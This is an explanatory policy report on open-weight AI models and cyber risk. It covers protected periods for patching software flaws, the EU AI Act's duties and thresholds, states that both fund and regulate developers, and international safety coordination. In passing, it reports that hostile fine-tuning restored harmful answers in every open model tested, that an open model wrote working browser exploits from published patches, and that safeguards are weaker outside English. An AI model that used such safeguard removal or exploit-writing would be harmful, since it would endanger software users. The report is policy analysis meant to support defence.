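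Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, calculates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That is not a safe forecast, because copying a leader's methods or outputs makes it much easier to get close to the leader than to overtake it.

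### Whether that is long enough to repair software

A flaw is fixed only when somebody has verified it, written a repair, tested it and got users to install it. Suppose that trusted users find flaws at a steady rate throughout a protected period of L days, and that each flaw takes T days from discovery to installation. The share fixed before the period ends is

1 − T/L

or zero if T is longer than L. Security researchers customarily give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, so 90 days is a reasonable middle case.

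| Protected period | Fixes take 30 days | Fixes take 90 days | Fixes take 150 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release) | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| 150 days (roughly Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3) | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| 240 days (CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 88% | 63% | 38% |

Faster repair can matter as much as a longer lag. With 150 days available, cutting the repair time from 90 days to 30 doubles the share of flaws fixed in time. Organisations that join late benefit much less. The Glasswing partners added on 2 June had about 94 of the 150 days left, so with 90-day repairs they would have fixed 4% of the flaws they found.

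The number of flaws is a separate problem. If partners and maintainers could together repair 50 a day, the first 10,000 would take 200 days. Partners can also use Mythos Preview to write repairs, but people still have to check them, and a hospital cannot replace its equipment every time somebody finds a flaw in it.

Publishing a fix can help attackers. Open-source developers often put a fix in their public code before users receive it, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can work out what was wrong. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for the Firefox browser. For six releases, the model produced working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at about $1,000 each. Projects like Firefox will have to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, or keep them secret until the update is ready.

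Trusted defenders can stay ahead of attackers after a protected period ends. By the time GLM-5.3 was public, many flaws had already been fixed, and trusted users had moved on to newer models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scores 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. A series of staged releases could keep the trusted group several months ahead of criminals indefinitely, but defenders outside the group would have roughly the same tools as the criminals.

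### The view from outside the trusted group

A government excluded from Glasswing still benefits when Apple, Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, because its country is safer once it installs the update. But those partners are unlikely to examine software that only one country uses, such as its tax system. The excluded government also has to trust that people who know about unrepaired flaws in everyone's software will not exploit them. Anthropic developed the project in close collaboration with the US government, and some governments will not find that reassuring.

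Such a government therefore has a reason to fund or adopt an open alternative. To the trusted group, this looks self-defeating, because a better open model also gives criminals everywhere a better tool. Suppose the partners are repairing ten flaws a day in widely used software, and an excluded state has 50 flaws in its own systems. If an open model of Mythos's ability arrives 30 days earlier, the state can start on its 50 flaws a month sooner, but the software it shares with everyone else will have 300 more unrepaired flaws at release than it would have had 30 days later. The state might still prefer the earlier release if the systems with those 50 flaws ran its hospitals or power stations.

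The protected period ends when the first open developer catches up, so more money for open models does not necessarily shorten it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* puts Mistral's models 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones. If a Chinese company publishes a comparable model after five months, a European programme that cuts its delay from 12 months to eight makes no difference to attackers. Extra funding could matter if Beijing stopped Chinese releases, or if other countries' money and customers went to the leading Chinese laboratories.

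Staged release has a time limit even if no excluded government reacts to it. Exclusion could shorten that limit by leading a state to fund an open model that then arrives sooner, but this full sequence is still a prediction. The closest evidence comes from South Korea, where officials cited Mythos to show how far the field had moved, and the government now plans a frontier programme partly for cyber defence. That programme does not start until March 2027, and the officials were reacting to what Mythos could do as well as to who could use it. European politicians promised more money for AI after the June directive, but they were responding to the loss of access to Fable, not to Glasswing. Z.AI was already publishing its models before Glasswing began, so there is little reason to think that exclusion from the project produced GLM-5.3.

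Anthropic could weaken the incentive by admitting more foreign defenders, as it did in June. Each addition makes a leak slightly more likely but also gives another country a reason to want the protected period to last.

### Making openness depend on demonstrated safety

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a developer may release a model more openly if it can show that doing so is safe. Most models could remain downloadable. If a frontier model crossed a danger threshold but was valuable for science, only verified researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank vets the scientists who use its medical data. Other people could experiment in a "sandbox" without being able to copy the model's weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, and that most of the world might then have no access to them.

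Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds, because international standards bodies work too slowly. Specialists in fields such as biology would help, and intelligence agencies could contribute secret information about threats. Agreement would still be difficult. They compare two reports on biological risks, one from the US National Academies and one from the research organisation RAND. Both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological weapon by itself, but they examined different kinds of AI and differed on how urgent the danger was. Two such groups could easily put the same model in different tiers.

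A state without its own testers would have to accept somebody else's judgement. Japan's AI safety institute published its own evaluation of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 30 October, and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Because the weights are public, no company or foreign government can withdraw permission for such a test, as Washington briefly did to Britain's institute this autumn. Moving dangerous models into closed tiers would end that independence unless the rules also guaranteed testers access.

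The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank where Özcan and colleagues wrote their proposal, combines tiers with a plan for European sovereignty. Public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, and the centre wants some of that to go to European developers of open-weight models, with a preference for products that have published safety evaluations. It would not force governments to buy open models where closed ones are much better. The plan would give a company like Mistral a good commercial reason to accept testing, but it would give a government less reason to hold back a model it has paid for.

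Most national models are too weak to reach any sensible danger threshold, so the difficulty starts near the frontier. Suppose a European model matched GLM-5.3's hacking ability next year. A fixed threshold might bar its publication even though criminals could already download GLM-5.3, and the governments that funded the European model would reasonably object. A threshold that rose with the best open model would allow publication but, like any test of marginal risk, would let the least cautious developer set the standard. One workable compromise is to require the same tests of every model above a fixed level, and to consider what is already public only when deciding whether to release the weights.

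A state whose model was the first to reach a dangerous level would find restraint harder to justify. If the next developer were three months behind and ignored the tiers, holding the model back would delay the danger by only three months. That delay could still help a great deal if defenders used the time well. The state would be more likely to agree to wait if it could still use the model, share it with trusted partners and expect the same restraint from its rivals.

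## Safety laws for model developers and states that both fund and regulate them

Tiers and thresholds bind developers only if they have the force of law. The most detailed such law is the European Union's AI Act. Some of the governments that negotiated it wanted domestic AI companies, and several now fund or buy from them. The pursuit of sovereignty can therefore affect safety rules while legislators are still writing them.

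### How sovereignty entered the AI Act

The Commission's original 2021 proposal mostly regulated uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Parliament's text exempted open-source components from much of the Act, but not open-source foundation models.

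France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties in November 2023, during the final negotiations. Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) quotes their joint paper, which supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed "un-tested norms". The three governments wanted the Act to regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. Companies that broke a code would at first have faced no sanctions, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The Decoder reports that the three governments feared an earlier proposal to bind only the largest developers, most of them American, would make customers trust smaller European developers less.

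Two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had been lobbying on the same subject. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that Mistral met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after its founding. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been the French minister for digital affairs until 2022, when he was still calling for more regulation. In 2023 he helped start an open letter in which 150 companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty". Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November. In its lobby papers, the company argued that the law should cover applications but not models, which became the German government's position.

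The meetings, the letter and the lobby papers are documented. At the time, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) also attributed the three governments' position to pressure from domestic AI companies. Corporate Europe Observatory goes further and infers that the two start-ups "tipped the scales" in the final deal, but other explanations are possible. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes a large campaign by American technology companies against the same rules. German officials had political reasons of their own, since an internal memo from April 2023 advised the economy ministry to make itself visible in AI.

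The start-ups didn't get everything they wanted either. The December 2023 deal imposed binding duties on model developers, backed by fines. But it dropped most of Parliament's broader requirements, such as checks on fundamental rights, and applied the strictest rules only to models above a training-compute threshold. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable".

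It is even harder to say who was responsible for the exemption for open models. Parliament had refused to exempt open foundation models, so the exemption came out of the final negotiations, when Mistral was lobbying hardest. Mistral had published its first weights that September and stood to benefit. But GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and other open-source supporters had asked for lighter rules in July, so the exemption can't be attributed to Mistral alone.

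Mistral's commitment to sovereignty had limits. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied on the Act. The companies announced the deal in February 2024, with a €15 million investment from Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament suspected that Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. The overlap does not prove this, but it suggests that governments should be careful about treating a company's interests as the country's.

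### What the Act asks of open models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to models that can generate language and were trained with more than about 10²³ operations, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The rules also cover foreign developers. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market, so Moonshot has duties under European law if Europeans can download Kimi K3.

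| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
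| Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission's *Recital 104* gives the legislators' reasons. A developer that publishes the weights and describes the architecture has already provided some of the transparency the Act is meant to ensure. But published weights do not reveal what data went into the model or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties on training data and copyright remain. If a model poses a systemic risk, meaning that it could cause serious harm on a large scale, its openness does not exempt the developer from any duty. This makes sense, because being able to inspect a model does not reduce the harm it could cause.

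Despite the dispute over it, the exemption saves open developers only some paperwork. It removes no safety testing requirement, because the Act does not require developers of ordinary closed models to assess such risks either.

Some open-weight models do not qualify for the exemption. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the licence must allow anyone to use, modify and distribute the model. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the Act does not define "open source", which gives the Commission some room to interpret the term. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission excluded licences that require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses. Kimi K3's licence requires such an agreement from large companies that sell access to the model, so the model would probably not qualify.

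### The 10²⁵ threshold

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing a systemic risk if it is equally capable or has as much impact. The developer of a model above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not create such a risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

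Switzerland's Apertus falls below the threshold. Its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, which is 63% of the threshold. The developers' own estimate is 67%. As an open model below the threshold, Apertus needs only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Its developers also tested it for dangerous uses, which the Act did not require.

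Most other state-funded models are smaller and are subject to the same light duties, but a somewhat larger project could cross the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. A 70-billion-parameter model would reach it after training on about 24 trillion tokens. Germany's planned SOOFI model, with about 100 billion parameters, would reach it after about 17 trillion tokens if it used all its parameters for every token.

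Adapting a foreign model is even less likely to trigger safety duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally counts as the developer of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The largest Polish PLLuM adaptation took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1% of what Meta used to train a Llama model of the same size.

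Kimi K3, by contrast, is almost certainly above the threshold. It uses 104 billion parameters per token, so its training would have reached 10²⁵ operations after 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it used, but it trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. The threshold therefore separates today's national models fairly well from the open models that worry safety researchers most.

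It may not do so for long. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from a Brussels think tank, questions whether training compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for estimating a model's risk. Kimi K2 was far more capable than Apertus, although its initial training took less than half as many operations. As training methods improve, a model could become dangerous without reaching the threshold, and the Commission would have to notice and designate it.

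Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local companies. This is better evidence of a conflict of interest than the events of 2023, because the reported aim was to help domestic firms. But Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also supported a revision, so a government can want a higher threshold for good reasons. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months and noted that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

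The consolidated law of 27 July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Raising it to 10²⁶ would help Mistral, whose Large 2 model took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate. It would probably also remove the presumption of systemic risk from Kimi K3, which has completed a simulated attack on a company network. The Commission could still designate Kimi K3 individually, but the burden of proof would shift from Moonshot to the Commission.

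American state laws add a revenue test. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. This spares small companies from rules they cannot afford to follow, but revenue is a poor measure of danger, particularly for open weights, because a developer can earn very little from a model that millions of people download. A publicly funded laboratory with no sales would be exempt from the main duties even if it built a frontier model, although California would still require it to publish some information and report serious incidents.

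### The Code of Practice and enforcement

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that does not sign must show that it complies in some other adequate way. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Mistral and Aleph Alpha but no Chinese companies. Meta had refused to sign.

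The safety chapter asks developers to assess, among other things, whether a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They have to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and explain the decision to the Commission's AI Office. The most demanding part for open-weight developers is that safeguards should withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how the model is released. One option in the Code is to withhold the weights at first.

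Nobody yet knows how to meet that standard fully. TamperBench found that at least one kind of tampering restored harmful answers in each of the 21 open-weight models it tested. If the AI Office read the Code strictly, it could object to the publication of any model with seriously dangerous knowledge. If it read the Code leniently, it would require little more than an honest attempt to meet the standard. The outcome will depend heavily on how the developer defines acceptable risk and how willing the AI Office is to challenge that definition.

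The Code also excuses a developer from protecting a model against theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. Similarly, the abandoned American export rule exempted closed models once somebody had published the weights of a more powerful one. In both cases, the release of an open-weight model abroad can weaken the duties of other developers.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, test a model and order the developer to reduce the model's risks. It can also restrict the model's sale or order the developer to withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal order could end European access to a hosted model, but it would not affect copies of open weights that people had already downloaded.

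The Commission therefore has most influence over an open model before its release. Under the Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, though it does not need permission to publish. Developers usually plan their training compute in advance, so the AI Office could learn of a large model while its weights are still private, but it would then need to act quickly.

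Legislators amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to delay rules for high-risk uses of AI. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendments did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also directs the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

The same amendments ban AI systems meant for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They also ban systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Open-weight models have done their clearest harm in this area, but the developer's duty has limits. The preventive safeguards need to withstand only foreseeable workarounds that involve no "significant technical modification", which probably excludes much hostile fine-tuning. If people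 get around the safeguards, the corrections the law expects depend partly on whether the release was open-source. Legislators evidently accepted that a developer cannot repair other people's copies. The law also forbids people to use AI to make the images, but police must find those users to enforce the ban.

### The sovereignty package of June 2026

Two months before enforcement began, the European Commission published *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), which says that the EU relies on foreign suppliers for more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. The plan accompanies proposed laws on chips and on cloud computing and AI, and includes a new strategy for open source.

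The strategy promises to support open-source AI, including foundation models and software for agents, and to build open software for Europe's public AI computing centres. It calls Mistral's open-weight models a "sovereign alternative" to closed systems. Public bodies would get advice on writing tenders that open-source suppliers can win, and the proposed cloud and AI law would encourage them to use open-source components.

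The Commission estimates that all the open-source measures need a modest €2 billion of public and private money over seven years, compared with about €200 billion for data centres by 2036. In Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source*, members of OpenForum Europe, which has promoted open source for 23 years, still called the package a landmark. Open Future's *Beyond Open Source* criticises the strategy for concentrating on code, since developers of open models also need data and computing power.

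The strategy is vague about the safety of open models. It says that Europe should develop them "taking into account the appropriate safeguards", but does not say what these are. It is more careful about ordinary software, where it warns that people can use AI to find flaws in public code and proposes security checks and money for maintenance. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (2026) measure progress partly by the share of funded projects that deliver open-source software or open models. This measure would count a project that published an untested model the same as one that published a thoroughly tested model.

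The AI Act, which the Commission could cite as already dealing with safety, requires risk assessments only for models with systemic risk, and most publicly funded models are well below the threshold. Neither the Act nor the strategy would therefore require a European programme to test such a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it. The lack of a required test is acceptable for a small translation model, but less so for a model just below the threshold.

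Since June the Commission has become less interested in building a European frontier model. It announced its AI gigafactories in February 2025 partly to train such models, and each is meant to have the computing power of at least 75,000 advanced AI chips. But Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*, reports that the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who also chairs Siemens, wants Europe to concentrate on using AI in industry. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said on 16 September that Europe need not develop frontier technology to get the most value from it, although it still needs its own computing power for national security. The gigafactory tender is continuing.

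This change makes a clash between European sovereignty and frontier safety less likely for now, because specialised industrial models will rarely be among the most dangerous. It also means that European companies will still need frontier models from abroad. If they choose open-weight ones, the EU may have a reason not to enforce the AI Act too strictly against the American and Chinese companies that publish them.

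### When the regulator is also the sponsor

France owns part of Mistral through its public investment bank, buys the company's products and has argued for lighter rules for companies like it. But the EU AI Act gives the European Commission, not national governments, exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, which partly separates the regulator from national sponsors.

Funding and regulation are less separate within the Commission. Its digital department manages the Open Source Strategy and also contains the AI Office, which enforces the Act. The EU has funded OpenEuroLLM, and the Commission promotes Mistral as an alternative to foreign suppliers. If a European open model failed a safety assessment, AI Office officials might have to stop a release that their colleagues had funded. The office's enforcement powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence of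 how it would act.

Public funding creates opportunities as well as conflicts, and each role a government takes on brings some of both.

| Government's role | Reason to be lenient | Leverage over safety |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | A blocked release makes the programme look like a failure | Conditions in the grant, before training starts |
| Shareholder | A delay can reduce the value of its shares | Information and a vote, if its stake is large enough |
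| Customer | Its own services may depend on the model | Safety tests as a condition of the contract |
| Regulator | Strict rules may favour foreign competitors | Orders and fines |

The best argument for public funding is that it lets governments set safety conditions for models that the law doesn't regulate. A government could fund a developer on the condition that it remove material about biological weapons from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering added less than 1% to the computing cost. For a model like Apertus, which used $12 million to $18 million of GPU time, that would be less than $180,000. A grant could also pay for outside testing and give the sponsor a say over publication. The Centre for Future Generations proposes giving developers of open models preferential access to public computing centres, and governments could make that access conditional on safety tests.

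Governments seem to have used this leverage unevenly so far, since publicly funded models differed widely in the Apertus team's safety tests. The Centre for Future Generations complains that European funding goes mostly to computing power and training, and comparatively little to protecting society from misuse.

A government's leverage over a developer also shrinks as it pays out the grant. Suppose it has paid €35 million of a €40 million grant when a safety test goes badly. Withholding the last €5 million may not deter a developer who can earn more by releasing the finished model, and the minister would have to explain what the first €35 million had bought. If the grant agreement gave the government a right to delay publication, its influence would no longer depend on the final payment, but a minister who wanted to announce a success might never use that right.

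The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power. Its Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety, and critics argued that it put promotion ahead of safety. In 1974 Congress split the agency and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The EU could likewise move the AI Office out of the department that promotes European AI. A smaller step would be to have an institute with no stake in the project test each publicly funded model near the threshold, and to publish a summary of the results before the weights are released. A government could still approve a risky release, but it would have to do so in public while there was time to object.

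## International safety coordination among states that want their own models

A state can enforce a safety law only against developers it can reach. The EU can fine a company that does business in Europe, but it has little hold over a laboratory elsewhere that posts weights online and sells nothing to Europeans. Keeping a dangerous model off the internet requires agreement among all the states whose companies could build one, and that group grows as more governments succeed in developing their own models. Testing models and reporting incidents require much less agreement, and governments have made more progress on them.

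### Why the least cautious developer decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why a group can do something harmful even if every member means well. When several agents could each take a step that affects everyone, and each judges its value with some error, the most optimistic agent acts, whatever the others think. In the late 1970s, for example, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than good.

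In the mathematical version, publishing a model has a true value V to the world, and each developer sees V plus a random error. If V is negative, the chance that a given developer wrongly thinks it positive is

p = 1 − F(−V)

where F(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. The chance that at least one of n developers makes this mistake and publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the release does harm of the same size (V = −1), each developer has a 16% chance of misjudging it. The chance that at least one of them publishes is about 50% with four developers and 65% with six.

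The second formula also works if p is a developer's chance of publishing, whatever the reason. Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.AI, Amazon and OpenAI have all published strong open-weight models. If six such developers each had a 10% chance of publishing a particular dangerous model, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%.

| Each developer's chance of publishing | 3 developers | 6 developers | 12 developers |
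|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| 10% | 27% | 47% | 72% |
| 20% | 49% | 74% | 93% |

A partial agreement can do little to prevent a release. If five of the six developers signed a treaty and each cut their chance of publishing to 1%, while the sixth stayed out and had a 50% chance, the chance that at least one would publish would be 52%. That is higher than the 47% when all six were at 10%, even though the average chance per developer is slightly lower.

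These figures assume that the developers decide independently, but they read the same research and often run the same tests. If all six relied entirely on one test that wrongly cleared dangerous models 10% of the time, the chance of at least one release would be 10% instead of 47%, but all six would publish whenever the test failed. Competition could raise the chance of a release, because a developer that expects a rival to publish within three months has less reason to wait. If this raised each developer's chance of publishing from 10% to 20%, the chance of at least one release would rise from 47% to 74%.

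Developers can also learn from each other's restraint. A discussion of the LessWrong post *rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the basic model of the unilateralist's curse excludes this possibility because it assumes that agents ignore what the others do. A company that saw five competitors withholding similar models might well conclude that it had missed something. But developers rarely announce decisions not to release a model, so the company may never find out.

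Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone is trying to serve the common good. Companies also want customers, and governments want independence, so a developer might publish a model even if it knew that the total harm outweighed the benefit. Developers also face this choice repeatedly. If each of the six developers faced it four times, with the same 10% chance of release each time, the chance of at least one release would be 92%.

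### Remedies and an objection

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents who can each act alone should make themselves less likely to do so, which they call the principle of conformity. The agents can share their evidence and try to agree. If that fails, each can allow for the possibility that its own estimate is the outlier. For example, when both the true value of acting and the errors in estimating it have a standard deviation of 1, an agent in a group of two should act only if it estimates the value at 0.54 or more, and in a group of four only at 1 or more. The agents can also defer to a common authority or rule, even when they disagree with it. For model developers, these remedies correspond roughly to joint testing, a safety margin and a binding limit.

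The same curse applies to a binding limit if any one party can block it. For example, if a treaty takes effect only after all signatories have ratified it, the most pessimistic government decides whether it takes effect. A treaty that needed every capable state would be hard to conclude, while one that left some of them out would leave the gap in the example above.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that acting alone is usually a good thing, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Authorities have often suppressed useful ideas, and it took only one dissenter to bring them out. The objection is reasonable for open weights, since most releases so far seem to have done more good than harm, and OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 proved exaggerated. If a model is beneficial, it helps that any of six developers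 can publish it. The case for coordination is therefore limited to models that could do severe and lasting damage, where one mistaken release could outweigh many useful ones.

### What governments have signed

Governments' coordination on AI began with safety. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not mention open weights or sovereignty.

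The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific commitments. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that meaningfully helps people outside government obtain chemical or biological weapons. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies separately promised to publish safety frameworks and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The sixteen included open-weight developers such as Meta, France's Mistral, the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute and China's Zhipu, now called Z.AI.

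But each company set its own thresholds. Two years later Z.AI, one of the signatories, published the weights of GLM-5.3 even though the model was strong at hacking. The least cautious developer may therefore be a company that signed.

The Paris summit of February 2025 moved towards access and investment. Its statement listed safety as one of seven qualities, calling for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". About 60 countries and organisations signed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused.

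The declaration from the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi stressed wide access to AI, treated open-source AI as one means of providing it, and called for respect for national sovereignty. More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed it, including the United States and China. Its commitments were voluntary, and the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI".

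China made its own offer in July 2026. Twenty-nine countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, on 16 July. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Brazil among the reported members, but no major Western democracy. The next day, President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he promised cooperation centres with ASEAN and the African Union, and 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries.

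Xi's speech supported both open models and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, quotes Xi's call to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", but notes that the second of his four main points was to "ensure security and controllability". Webster concluded in August that China had not yet decided how to balance the two. The October export draft, with its automatic licences for open releases, left Beijing able to favour either one.

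The offer also suits Chinese laboratories that are short of computing power. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, doubts how much independence countries will gain by accepting the offer, since they may come to rely on Chinese technical standards and hardware instead.

Ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) met to discuss digital policy and AI on 23 July, a week after the release of Kimi K3. Meyers and colleagues open their analysis of a possible ban on open weights with that meeting. APEC includes the United States, China, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Indonesia. Its commitments are not binding, and it works by consensus, so its ministers can agree only to what both producer states, the United States and China, will accept.

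The United Nations has the widest membership. Its 2024 Global Digital Compact counts open AI models among "digital public goods", alongside open-source software and open data. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Graylin and colleagues report that it drew more than 1,500 submissions, and that most groups outside government ranked safety first while governments gave priority to building capacity. The secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a global fund for skills, data and affordable computing power.

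| Text or meeting | Openness and sovereignty | Safety | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Neither | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No country that attended |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Innovation and inclusion as goals beside safety | Thresholds for severe risks | China |
| Paris, 2025 | AI should be "open" | One aim among several | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Open-source AI for wider access; respect for sovereignty | Voluntary measures | Neither producer state |
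| WAICO and Xi's speech, 2026 | Open source, training and shared development | "Security and controllability" | Major Western democracies |
| UN process, 2024–2026 | Open models as public goods; capacity building | A scientific panel | The United States opposed the panel |

### Whether sovereignty displaced safety

Judging by the sequence, demands for sovereignty seem to have pushed safety out of these texts, and some evidence supports this. France used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI, and the submissions to the UN suggest that many governments worry more about being left behind than about catastrophes. Stanford FSI found much the same in debates about sovereignty.

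The largest retreat came from the United States, which does not depend on any other country's models. It had a new administration by the time of the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit statement, and neither objected because it was a dependent state that wanted its own model. Britain's reason was nearly the opposite of the American one, because it thought the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

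Pursuing sovereignty has not stopped the governments that spend most on national AI from cooperating on safety testing. South Korea hosted the 2024 summit and started its national model contest a year later. France, Japan, Singapore and the EU have all funded national or regional models, and all belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. Interest in both sovereignty and safety rose in the second half of 2026. The loss of access to Fable in June increased demand for independence, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July increased demand for safety.

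The pursuit of sovereignty therefore seems to have changed what governments wanted from the summits more than it weakened their existing commitments. None of the declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi restricts the publication of weights, and the first of them, in 2023, came before most national programmes began. The pursuit of sovereignty may make such a restriction harder to add, because more governments now stand to lose from it.

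### Testing and incident reporting

The network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Britain and the United States have since dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, and the network now describes its subject as the measurement, evaluation and science of advanced AI. These changes suggest less political enthusiasm for safety, but the institutes have continued their technical work, including a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3.

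Open weights have made some of this work easier. For the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Every institute could run the same file, so differences in their results had to come from their methods. In a second exercise, institutes tested two more models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. They found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English and that people still had to check the automatic scoring. These findings are useful to a government that adapts a foreign model to its own language.

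Testing survives openness better than limits on release do, because one careful tester can be enough, while a single careless developer can defeat a limit. If each of six institutes had a 10% chance of noticing a dangerous ability, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one would notice is again

1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%

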